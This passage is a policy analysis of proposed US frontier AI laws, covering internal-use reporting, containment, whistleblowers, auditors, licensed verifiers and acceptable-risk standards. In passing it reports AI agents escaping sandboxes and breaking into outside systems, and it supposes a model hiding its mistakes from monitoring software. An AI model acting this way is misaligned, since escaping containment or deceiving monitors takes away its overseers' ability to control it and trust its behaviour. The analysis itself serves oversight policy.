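The government can also write the disclosure rules without setting any safety standard. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which Beyer introduced in March 2026 with Jacobs and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must tell the public about their training data and algorithms. Beyer and Jacobs have since moved from disclosure rules to rules on company conduct, as two of SAFE's three sponsors.

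### California's first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, already requires large developers to write and publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how the state should implement the act.

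They describe SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers regulate too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. The law is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Because companies have most of the expertise, it relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, while government bodies check what they say.

After the first year, the central issue of how detailed a framework should be is still open. The Carnegie study lists it among the choices California has to make, and the July text would give the Under Secretary 180 days to settle it for the whole country. The study also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, so the "verify" half of the scheme is lagging behind the "trust" half. This fits with Khan's view that public documents are the easiest part of a federal system to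 set up, because companies and states have already produced templates.

During the same year, frontier models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. The danger can therefore grow even while a state has a disclosure law in force. The published frameworks did not necessarily fail, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them.

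The study says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", although it is not hostile to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the earlier California report that proposed "trust but verify", and he has since joined Anthropic.

A year earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had reached a harsher conclusion in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025): "Mere transparency is insufficient". The group pointed out that several companies had themselves reported a rising risk that their models could help people create biological threats, and that several had caught people using their models for cyberattacks. It argued that the public knew more about the danger as a result but was no safer.

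### The case against company-written rules

By September 2026, this had become a common demand. On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Two days later, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind his state's frontier AI law.

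Their main request was that the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers and the public could not tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. Voluntary transparency had helped, but companies decided how far it went.

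Much of this argument supports mandatory disclosure and independent checks, both of which the July text would provide. If the problem is that nobody can see whether a company keeps its promises, Congress can require the company to publish them and undergo an audit. To show that the government should also write the standards, the signatories need to show that companies will choose bad ones even under public scrutiny. Their evidence for this is fairly general. They cite the technology industry's record and say that AI companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users.

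Incentives provide a better argument. A company that sets its own threshold knows which models it wants to sell next year and what its competitors are about to release. In the example above, Sedge cut its testing from four weeks to one, published its reasons and broke no law. If its competitors did the same, testing would weaken across the industry, even though every company disclosed the change. A government standard of four weeks would prevent this, and it might even suit a company that would prefer to test for longer but fears losing customers.

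ARI's own minimum condition is less demanding than the letter. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI asks for safety standards "not set by developers alone" and recognises that much of the technical expertise is inside the companies. A strict version of the July text's minimum requirements could arguably meet that condition.

### Would government standards go out of date?

The usual objection to fixed technical standards is that AI changes too fast for them. A regulator might require a particular test of hacking ability, and a year later every new model might score close to 100% on it. Companies would still have to run the test, even though it no longer showed which models were more dangerous. A required safeguard could also become outdated once attackers learned to get around it.

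Changing a federal regulation is slow, too. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have to publish each proposed regulation, take public comments and explain the final version. The sponsors defended the June draft in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), arguing that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same kinds of technology as the companies they assess.

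It is also unclear what a good standard would require. According to Khan, there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons are unsettled. A regulator that had to publish precise limits within six months might have to set them without an established basis.

These are good reasons to avoid very detailed standards, but they have less bearing on who should write the standards. A regulator could require that a model's safeguards withstand four weeks of attack by independent specialists using the best methods available at the time. The specialists would change their methods every few months, but the regulation could stay the same. Company frameworks also go out of date, and the July text requires a company to update its framework only if the company decides an update is appropriate.

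A more serious difficulty is that the government may lack the staff to write good standards. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, compares the July text with the June draft. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but the July text has neither provision. It creates the Under Secretary in a one-sentence definition, and the fees collected from large developers can cover only the cost of registering them.

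The same official would have 180 days to issue the minimum requirements for frameworks, the criteria for modifications and the rules for licensed verifiers. If the minimum requirements came late, companies would still have to publish their frameworks on time, without any federal minimum to follow.

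## Monitoring models that are still inside the company

A developer owes a transparency report only when it releases a model. Suppose Sedge, the retail group's AI division, finishes training a model on 10 January and its engineers start using it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Sedge opens the model to customers on 20 June. Under the July FRONTIER text, it must publish a report by that date but doesn't have to tell the public anything about the model earlier. Sedge could also keep the large model for its own staff and sell only a smaller one trained on the large model's output. The large model would never need a report, and neither would the smaller one if its training took less than 10^26 operations.

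Several other proposals also tie oversight to a model's release. Under the June executive order, companies were to volunteer access 30 days before release. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would ban anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with the bill's rules for developers, according to the text on Congress.wiki. S. 5061, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July, would make developers give the NSA access at least 21 days before "introducing a model into interstate or foreign commerce", according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In food and drug law, similar wording usually refers to shipping a product, so the requirement would probably not cover a model that stays on Sedge's own computers.

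A model can do damage before it is released to customers, though. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The agent was running on two models, one of them an internal prototype. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

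### Registration

The July text has two routine channels that do not depend on release. The first is registration. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and paid a fee. This requirement takes effect a year after enactment or 90 days after the company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The word "develop" extends the duty to a company still training its model.

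The text does not give the Under Secretary a licensing authority's power to turn a company down. The statement is mostly about the company. Sedge would have to give its business names, main address, US offices, three points of contact and major owners, but it would not have to name any of its models.

The ownership rules depend on whether the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, along with anyone who did in the past five years. For a publicly traded one, the threshold is 50%. A foreign state fund with a 30% stake in a private lab would appear in the statement, but the lab could leave it out after going public. Securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a listed company disclose their stakes, which narrows this gap.

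The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the information changes materially. The Under Secretary publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day. This alone would hardly deter a large developer, since a company that barely meets the spending test for that category spends about $900,000 a day on AI. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

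### The quarterly summary

The government would learn more from the second channel. At least every three months, a large developer must confidentially send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its frontier models. The developer can propose another reasonable schedule in writing, and the Under Secretary can accept it.

Suppose Sedge sends a summary on 1 January and its engineers start using a new model on 12 January. The Under Secretary might not hear about the model until 1 April. A better schedule could add a summary within a week of any new model going into use, but Sedge would have to propose it.

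The bill does not specify what the summary must contain. Sedge could report that its engineers use two unreleased models, that neither could help a novice make a pathogen, and that its monitoring software caught 14 attempts to get around restrictions. It could also send one paragraph concluding that the risk is low. Either would seem to satisfy the bill. The Under Secretary may issue regulations on the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for these submissions, and could probably use them to require a list of models, the date each went into use and the number of staff with access.

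Even a full summary would leave out a lot:

- **Training plans.** Sedge could begin training a model ten times larger than its last one without telling the government. The first sign of it might be a summary sent after the staff had started using the model.
- **Computing power.** Neither channel requires a developer to report how many chips it has or how much of their time goes to training.
- **Raw logs.** These record what each AI agent did, command by command. If Sedge reports 14 attempts to get around restrictions, the Under Secretary cannot tell from the summary whether the software was watching all of the company's agents or a tenth of them.

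For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would fill some of these gaps, since its assessment also has to cover internal use.

The meaning of "internal use" is also unclear, because the July text elsewhere lists "development, deployment, or internal use" as three separate activities. If internal use excludes development, the required summary does not have to cover a model that engineers are still testing, even though the agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a broader duty to report catastrophic risk from a developer's models "including internal use". The bill sets up a channel for these broader reports but requires only those on internal use. The sponsors could resolve this by adding the word "development".

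The June draft more clearly covered an important risk, that a model used inside the company could circumvent oversight. Roll Call reported that the draft would have required safety frameworks to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including this risk. The July text would require them to explain only how the company decides whether to use a model internally. The Under Secretary could restore the missing requirement through the minimum requirements for frameworks.

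Larch, the startup with $30 million in revenue, would not have to use either channel. It could train a frontier model and use it internally for years, and the government would hear nothing unless a critical safety incident occurred. This is a serious weakness in the revenue test, because a company that does not release its best model may well have little revenue.

### How the other proposals compare

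The quarterly summary comes from California's SB 53, under which large developers already send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The July text is slightly stricter. A developer needs the Under Secretary's agreement to use a different schedule, while in California it only has to inform the office. The July text also requires a summary of "an" assessment, so the company has to make one, whereas a company could read California's "any" assessment as requiring nothing if it has not made one.

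OpenAI's blueprint builds on the state measures, so it would probably keep a duty of this kind. It would also require an account of progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would mostly cover work inside the company. The government would examine unreleased models most closely in the CAISI evaluation that Khan discusses. But that evaluation takes place before a release, so it might not cover a model that the company never meant to release.

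Moran's bill, by contrast, would require companies to report a model's dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A prototype can have such capabilities before anyone outside the company uses it, so the bill seems to cover internal models. But a company that does not test its prototype for a dangerous ability is unlikely to find one, and so has nothing to report. A duty to assess the risk regularly, like the one in the July text, gives companies less reason to avoid testing.

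SAFE's sponsors clearly have internal models in mind, since Jacobs complained about models breaking out of test environments. In their November outline, they promised federal safety requirements for frontier AI, which would cover internal models if the requirements apply during training and internal use as well as at release. The same condition applies to MONITOR, whose new regulator would add little to the July text on internal models unless developers had to report to it before release.

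Under these proposals, the government would still not know how much of a company's research its AI does. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, has tried to fill that gap with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. According to his office, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

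The main tool for monitoring these models is the agreement under which the government tests a model before release. According to PolicyRisk's *HR10180* (2026), the bill would bar NIST from signing such an agreement unless it required the developer to disclose three things on request: any metric it already keeps of how AI helped build the system, an estimate of how much of that work happened without human review, and the method behind the estimate. If Sedge's agents wrote 80% of the code for its next model and people reviewed half of that code, NIST could find out that 40% of the code had no human review. But a developer that signs no testing agreement would not have to disclose any of this, and one that keeps no metric would have less to disclose.

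Asking for an estimate may still be wiser than trying to ban self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, a data scientist who is cautious about new regulation, doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without a clear definition of self-improvement. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. He finds it more practical, at least in principle, to make labs evaluate their internal models before using them to develop successors, although someone would have to set the criteria. The July text leaves the criteria mostly to the company, subject to whatever minimum the Under Secretary sets.

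### The push for containment rules

Reporting a risk to the government does not stop a model from getting out of its test environment. In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had supported the June draft, said he wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act. Containment means keeping a model inside its test environment, for instance by cutting off internet access and giving it no real passwords. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill assumes containment and encourages third parties to check it. He wanted the bill to include "explicit containment prescription guidelines". He hoped a committee would amend the bill and vote on it in September.

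He was right that the July text is weak here, since it never mentions containment. Sedge's yearly auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, but the check might come months after a dangerous test.

However, a law that only required a sandbox, a test environment built to isolate a model, would not have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI's agent escaped from one. A useful rule would have to specify how strong the containment must be. It could, for example, require outside specialists to try to break out of the environment before the developer uses it to test a model's hacking ability with safeguards off. It would also need exceptions, because some tests only make sense on the open internet. Subramanyam was still looking for advice on how to word such a rule.

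### What employees can report

An engineer may know things that her company leaves out of its summary. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the remedies as reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, compensatory damages, litigation costs and attorney's fees. An engineer on $300,000 a year who won her case after 18 months out of work would get her job back and $900,000 in back pay, before interest and damages.

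According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft protected employees only when they reported a "violation", meaning a breach of federal rules on how companies build, release or run AI. If the engineer reported that Sedge had skipped a test promised in its framework, she would be protected, because the draft required companies to follow their frameworks. But if she reported that an unreleased model had learned to hide its mistakes from the monitoring software, and that her managers did not care, she might have no protection unless the framework or the law covered this. A vague framework would therefore also leave a company's employees with less protection.

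The draft took this provision from H.R. 3460, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte sponsors. The Senate version, which Iowa Republican Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, also covers a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It should therefore protect the engineer in the second case. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks.

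The July FRONTIER text has no whistleblower section. The engineer could use its confidential channel for members of the public, but that channel accepts only reports of critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public. If Sedge found out about her report and fired her, the bill would give her no remedy. Obernolte and Trahan may expect H.R. 3460 to pass separately, but until it does, this is a large gap in a system that otherwise relies on companies' own accounts of what happens inside them.

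### Protecting what the government collects

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because a summary might show a competitor which unreleased models a lab has and how it uses them. The July text lets developers redact what they publish, but not what they send to the government. Sedge can protect itself by leaving detail out of the summary, but this makes the summary less useful.

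The text requires the Under Secretary to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect the reports from unauthorised access. But it exempts only the licensed verifiers' material, not the internal-use summaries, from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. That act's general exemption for confidential business information would probably cover the summaries, but SB 53 avoids the doubt by expressly exempting such summaries from California's public records law.

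State attorneys general could also opt in to receive these summaries. The Under Secretary could write rules for sending them securely, but the bill's need-to-know rule applies to the Under Secretary, not to the states. If 30 states opted in, 30 more offices would hold copies, each with its own computer security and subject to its own state's public records law.

A collection of summaries from every leading lab would interest a foreign intelligence service, especially if they described weaknesses in the labs' monitoring. But the July text requires so little that a thief would get no weights or logs. Warner's bill is riskier because developers would have to give the NSA their model weights before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), so a breach there could expose the models themselves. It would be safer to leave the most sensitive records at the company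 and send inspectors to read them. The July text already lets large developers insist that their yearly auditors read records on site, and government evaluators could do the same.

The shortage of expert staff is the hardest objection to answer. If ten companies counted as large, the Under Secretary would receive 40 summaries a year, which two people could easily read. But judging whether a summary is believable takes someone who knows how such models behave, and AI companies pay those people far more than the government normally does. The June draft included dedicated funding and higher pay for experts, which would have supported what LawAI calls CAISI's "quasi-regulatory role", but the July text has neither. The July text also requires the Under Secretary to report to Congress each year on critical safety incidents but not on the internal-use summaries, so Congress might not find out if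 nobody qualified was reading them.

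## Private auditors and licensed verifiers

The July FRONTIER text gives the government no dedicated money for experts, so it relies on private firms to inspect AI companies. This idea has become popular, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers versions from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. In their September letter, ARI and its allies insisted that audits be "both mandatory and conducted independently".

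An outside firm can check whether a company complies with its safety framework or whether the framework itself is adequate. These are separate checks because a company can fully comply with an inadequate framework. Sedge, for example, promises four weeks of outside testing before a release. A firm checking compliance would go through Sedge's records to see whether the testing lasted four weeks, while a firm checking adequacy would have to work out whether four weeks is long enough.

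According to the lawmakers' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the June draft required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier to check both compliance and adequacy. The July FRONTIER text separates the two jobs. Every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check compliance, and the auditor needs no licence. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verifier to judge adequacy. For now, Sedge would need only the auditor, and Larch would need neither.

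### The yearly audit

Under the independence rules, neither Sedge nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and Sedge may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, which includes having employed or contracted with people who know frontier model safety. But Sedge chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. It is also unclear whether a consulting contract would count as a financial interest. American law bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, but the July text has no rule that specific.

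Sedge must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything Sedge has published under the act. Sedge may impose strict security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on site and forbidding copying or note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether Sedge has "substantially complied" with its framework, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess Sedge's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

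Suppose Sedge released five models during the year and tested one for 19 days instead of 28. The auditor could still conclude that Sedge substantially complied, but would have to describe the short test if it was material. Sedge would have a strong reason to argue that the short test was immaterial, because breaking the framework violates federal law and the report would be good evidence against the company.

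The audit also depends on what Sedge wrote down at the time. Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article for accountants, but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The criticism is fair, because the audit and verification sections require companies to keep finished reports and the verifier's supporting material for years, but not to log tests as they run them. If Sedge's engineers reconstructed the testing dates from memory in December, the auditor might have nothing better to check them against.

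Sedge must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the attorney general and any state attorneys general who have opted in. The bill's general rule on redactions also entitles the Under Secretary to a full copy. The attorney general, who would bring any federal lawsuit, can ask for the report but apparently gets only the redacted version. The sponsors may not have intended this. One of the bill's supporters asked them to clarify some of the auditing provisions, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

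The July text also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, although it gives Sedge a deadline for hiring an auditor.

### The licensed verifier

Suppose Sedge's AI spending passes $10 billion and it becomes a very large developer. It must now hire a licensed verifier as well, for an ongoing assessment that covers internal use of its models as well as releases. The verifier decides how often to report, with a maximum interval of six months. If it finished a report on 1 September, the process would run like this:

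1. On 1 September, the verifier sends the report to Sedge and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Sedge cannot hold back a bad one.
2. By 15 September, Sedge tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended correction.
3. Within seven days, the verifier gives Sedge a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By 1 October, Sedge sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the original report and a redacted copy.

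The report has to describe the methods used, any limits on the verifier's access, any weaknesses in Sedge's safeguards and the corrections needed. If an official thinks Sedge has redacted too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days. The bill has no such procedure for frameworks or transparency reports.

The verifier can report a change before its next regular report is due. Suppose that on 10 November it learns that Sedge's model can now find flaws in hospital software, and decides that its September finding no longer holds. It has seven days to send a supplemental report to Sedge and the Under Secretary. Sedge then has a week to reply, and the verifier has another week to judge the reply. Sedge must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. The public might never hear about this, because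 the duty to publish covers only the regular reports.

If the verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's findings or after a critical safety incident.

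The verifier has little power over less urgent problems. Sedge can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, grant it access or answer its report, but the section sets no penalty for failing to make the corrections. Sedge could reply that it will adopt two of the five corrections, receive an opinion calling this inadequate, forward that opinion to the Under Secretary and make no further corrections. The Under Secretary must issue rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, although in context the phrase may refer to corrections by verifiers.

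| | Yearly auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| What it checks | Whether the company follows its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Licence | None | From the Under Secretary |
| Financial ties | No financial interest on either side; pay cannot depend on results | Left to regulations |
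| Limits on access | Company may restrict notes and copies and require on-site reading | Reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets |
| Reports | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The company | The company and the Under Secretary |

As the row on financial ties shows, only the rules for auditors ban paying for results, which is odd because a verifier's judgment is worth far more to a company. The Under Secretary would have to write a similar rule for verifiers, and probably would, since the bill calls for regulations on conflicts of interest.

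### Getting and losing a licence

A firm that wants a licence must send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan must describe the tests and methods the firm would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that companies made them, and how it would keep up as models change. It also lists the firm's subcontractors and its staff's technical qualifications. A verifier may hire specialists for part of an assessment, such as a laboratory with expertise in pathogens, but remains responsible for their work.

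Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's safety standard. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

The Under Secretary must revoke the firm's licence on finding that its plan was materially misleading, that its methods have become obsolete, or that a material change has compromised its independence. The firm also loses its licence if it departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if it fails to meet its other duties under the section.

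A verifier can also lose its licence over a client's failure. If a model it verified turns out not to meet the safety standard, the verifier keeps its licence only if it can show that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the company did not act. This gives verifiers good reason to look hard for problems. It may also lead them to pad their reports with every weakness they can think of, because they risk their licence by omitting a warning but not by adding an unnecessary one.

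A verifier faces much less risk of liability. The July text makes a licensed verifier immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill uses the definition of that term from the federal law that shields vaccine makers in health emergencies. Suppose Sedge's verifier is short of staff and reuses last year's test results, and the model then helps someone kill 60 people. The victims' families would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knowing that it had no justification and disregarding an obvious risk. They could not demand the verifier's internal documents until a court had considered whether to dismiss the case.

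A company that lost $2 billion of equipment in the same incident could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied, but the yearly auditor has no such protection.

One reason for some immunity is that a single lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt a small testing firm. Without protection, firms might stay out of the market or be unable to buy insurance. But the immunity goes further than is needed to solve this problem. Congress could cap a careless verifier's liability at, say, ten times its fee, which would let it buy insurance and still give it a financial reason to be careful.

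### What counts as acceptable risk

The verifier has to judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan had already listed the phrase among the defined terms in the June draft.

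The obvious way to apply this is to compare expected values:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of harm

Suppose Sedge's new model has an 80% chance of producing $5 billion in benefits for its users over a year, for an expected benefit of $4 billion. The verifier worries about one catastrophe, in which a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 20,000 people.

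To compare deaths with dollars, the verifier needs a value for preventing a death. Federal agencies use roughly $13 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. At that value, the attack would do $260 billion of harm. Another verifier might use $5 million, for instance because it expects many victims to live in poorer countries, where governments use lower values. That would make the harm $100 billion.

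| Chance of the attack in a year | Expected harm at $13 million per death | Expected harm at $5 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.6 billion: passes | $1 billion: passes |
| 1 in 50 | $5.2 billion: fails | $2 billion: passes |
| 1 in 20 | $13 billion: fails | $5 billion: fails |

If the chance is 1 in 50, the result depends entirely on the value assigned to a life. At the higher value, the result depends on whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 50, and nobody can currently measure the chance that precisely. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and Sedge could hire the one more likely to pass it.

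The top row may be the most troubling, because both verifiers would approve a model with a 1% chance of helping to kill 20,000 people within a year. The standard has no upper limit on risk, so if the model's benefits doubled, Sedge could impose twice the risk on everyone else. Regulators also weigh benefits against risks when they approve medicines, but the patient who takes a drug usually gets the benefit and bears the risk, while the people killed in this attack might never have used Sedge's model.

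The standard also would not require every cheap precaution. If the chance of the attack was 1 in 100 and a $10 million filter would halve it, the filter would prevent $1.3 billion of expected harm on the higher value. The filter would clearly be worth installing, but the model already meets the standard without it.

The definition also does not specify whether "anticipated benefits" means the total or only what the model adds beyond existing alternatives. Under the second reading, if Sedge's customers could get $3.6 billion of the same benefits from a competitor's product, Sedge's model adds only $400 million and fails in every cell of the table.

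The method fails for the worst risks. At $13 million each, the lives of eight billion people are valued at about $100 quadrillion, so even a 1 in 20 million chance of human extinction would outweigh a benefit of $4 billion. No test can show that a risk is that small. A verifier who counted extinction could therefore approve hardly anything, while leaving it out would mean ignoring what many people see as the main danger.

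A rule that demanded zero risk would ban every frontier model, and any other rule has to accept some risk in return for some benefit. The bill does not require verifiers to compare the two in dollars, so they could use broad categories. Those categories would still depend on assumptions about probabilities and lives, but the assumptions would be harder to see. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to set a value per death, a method for estimating probabilities and a ceiling on risk. Different verifiers' results would then at least be comparable.

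### Verifiers in the later proposals

Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER text both rely on independent verification organizations instead of having the government test models directly, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies.

A verifier's work would probably matter more under MONITOR, because the bill requires approval before a company can release a model. A bad assessment could presumably keep the model off the market. The revised FRONTIER text is less demanding. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say the revised text has no binding federal safety standards, so much depends on the standards its verifiers use to assess companies. If Trahan kept the July definition of acceptable risk, she also kept the problems in Sedge's example.

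The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Companies could therefore hire existing testing organizations without waiting for an Under Secretary to write regulations and approve plans. But the government could not punish a careless evaluator by revoking its licence. The yearly audit in the July text has the same weakness, though it matters less there because checking compliance takes less judgment than deciding how much risk is acceptable.

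### The deadline of 31 December 2026

The White House accord will put auditors into companies sooner than any bill could. The six companies agreed a schedule with the SI Force on 3 December, under which each must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. Each must also form an internal team to do the same job, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan reports that their standards for internal controls and their board reviews are due in January.

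Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract but not to audit a frontier AI company, so a company could meet the 31 December deadline before its auditor had started work. The schedule is also awkward because auditors would be in place before the control standards that they would presumably check.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton, the SI Force's chair, may let AI companies create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security, which could set some of those standards. American stockbrokers have worked under a similar body for decades, but a federal agency supervises it and can overrule it. Without such supervision, the six companies would write the rules and pay the auditors who check compliance.

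### What Anthropic and OpenAI already allow

Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside assessors access before the December meeting. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

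OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organization to delay publication.

Access like an employee's may be better than what a verifier would get under the July text, because people who work in a company every day can notice problems that nobody would think to write down. But the comparison to bank examiners makes the arrangement sound better than it is. A bank examiner works for the government and cannot be removed by the bank, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

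The redaction rules differ in the same way. A verifier's published report could omit material only for reasons the bill lists, and the Under Secretary could review each omission and read the full version. Under the voluntary agreements, the companies decide what to redact. OpenAI also negotiates the scope of each assessment, while the July text entitles a verifier to whatever it reasonably needs.

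### Can anyone test for these risks yet?

Supporters of mandatory verification largely agree with an objection its critics can make, that the science is not ready. Fathom, the organization that developed the licensed-verifier model, is one of the July bill's main backers. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed on the June draft, someone from Fathom wrote that we are "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs" and rely almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

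Fathom treats this as a reason to license verifiers now. If the tests do not exist, competing firms with paying customers may invent them faster than a government office would. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a related case for the July text. He prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in law because verifiers can change their methods as models change. The licensing rules support his argument, since a verifier must plan how to keep its methods current and loses its licence if they become obsolete.

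This is a good argument about the long run, but licensing the first verifiers would still be a problem. The Under Secretary can license a firm only after finding its whole plan adequate to ensure acceptable risk. An official who took that literally might license nobody, and the duty to hire a verifier would never begin, because its starting date depends on the first licence. A more lenient official would let verifiers vouch for models using tests that Fathom considers inadequate. The yearly audit avoids most of this problem, because an auditor can count the days of testing without new science.

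### Who pays the verifier?

A firm that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please that company. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A verifier would be in a similar position, with fewer customers. If it had two clients and lost one over a harsh report, it could lose half its income.

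Fathom and King both see competition among verifiers as a strength. It could lead firms to develop better tests, but it could also make them more lenient, because the companies being assessed choose their verifiers. King proposes to counter this by revoking the licences of verifiers whose work is biased or shoddy. The Under Secretary could detect some of that work by ordering a second assessment to reproduce the first, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

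These checks are better than anything the rating agencies faced before 2008, but they work only if the Under Secretary has staff who can recognise a bad assessment. It would be simpler for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. Sedge would still bear the cost, but it couldn't choose its verifier. This would probably need an amendment, since the July text requires developers to hire their own verifiers.

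### Are there enough qualified firms?

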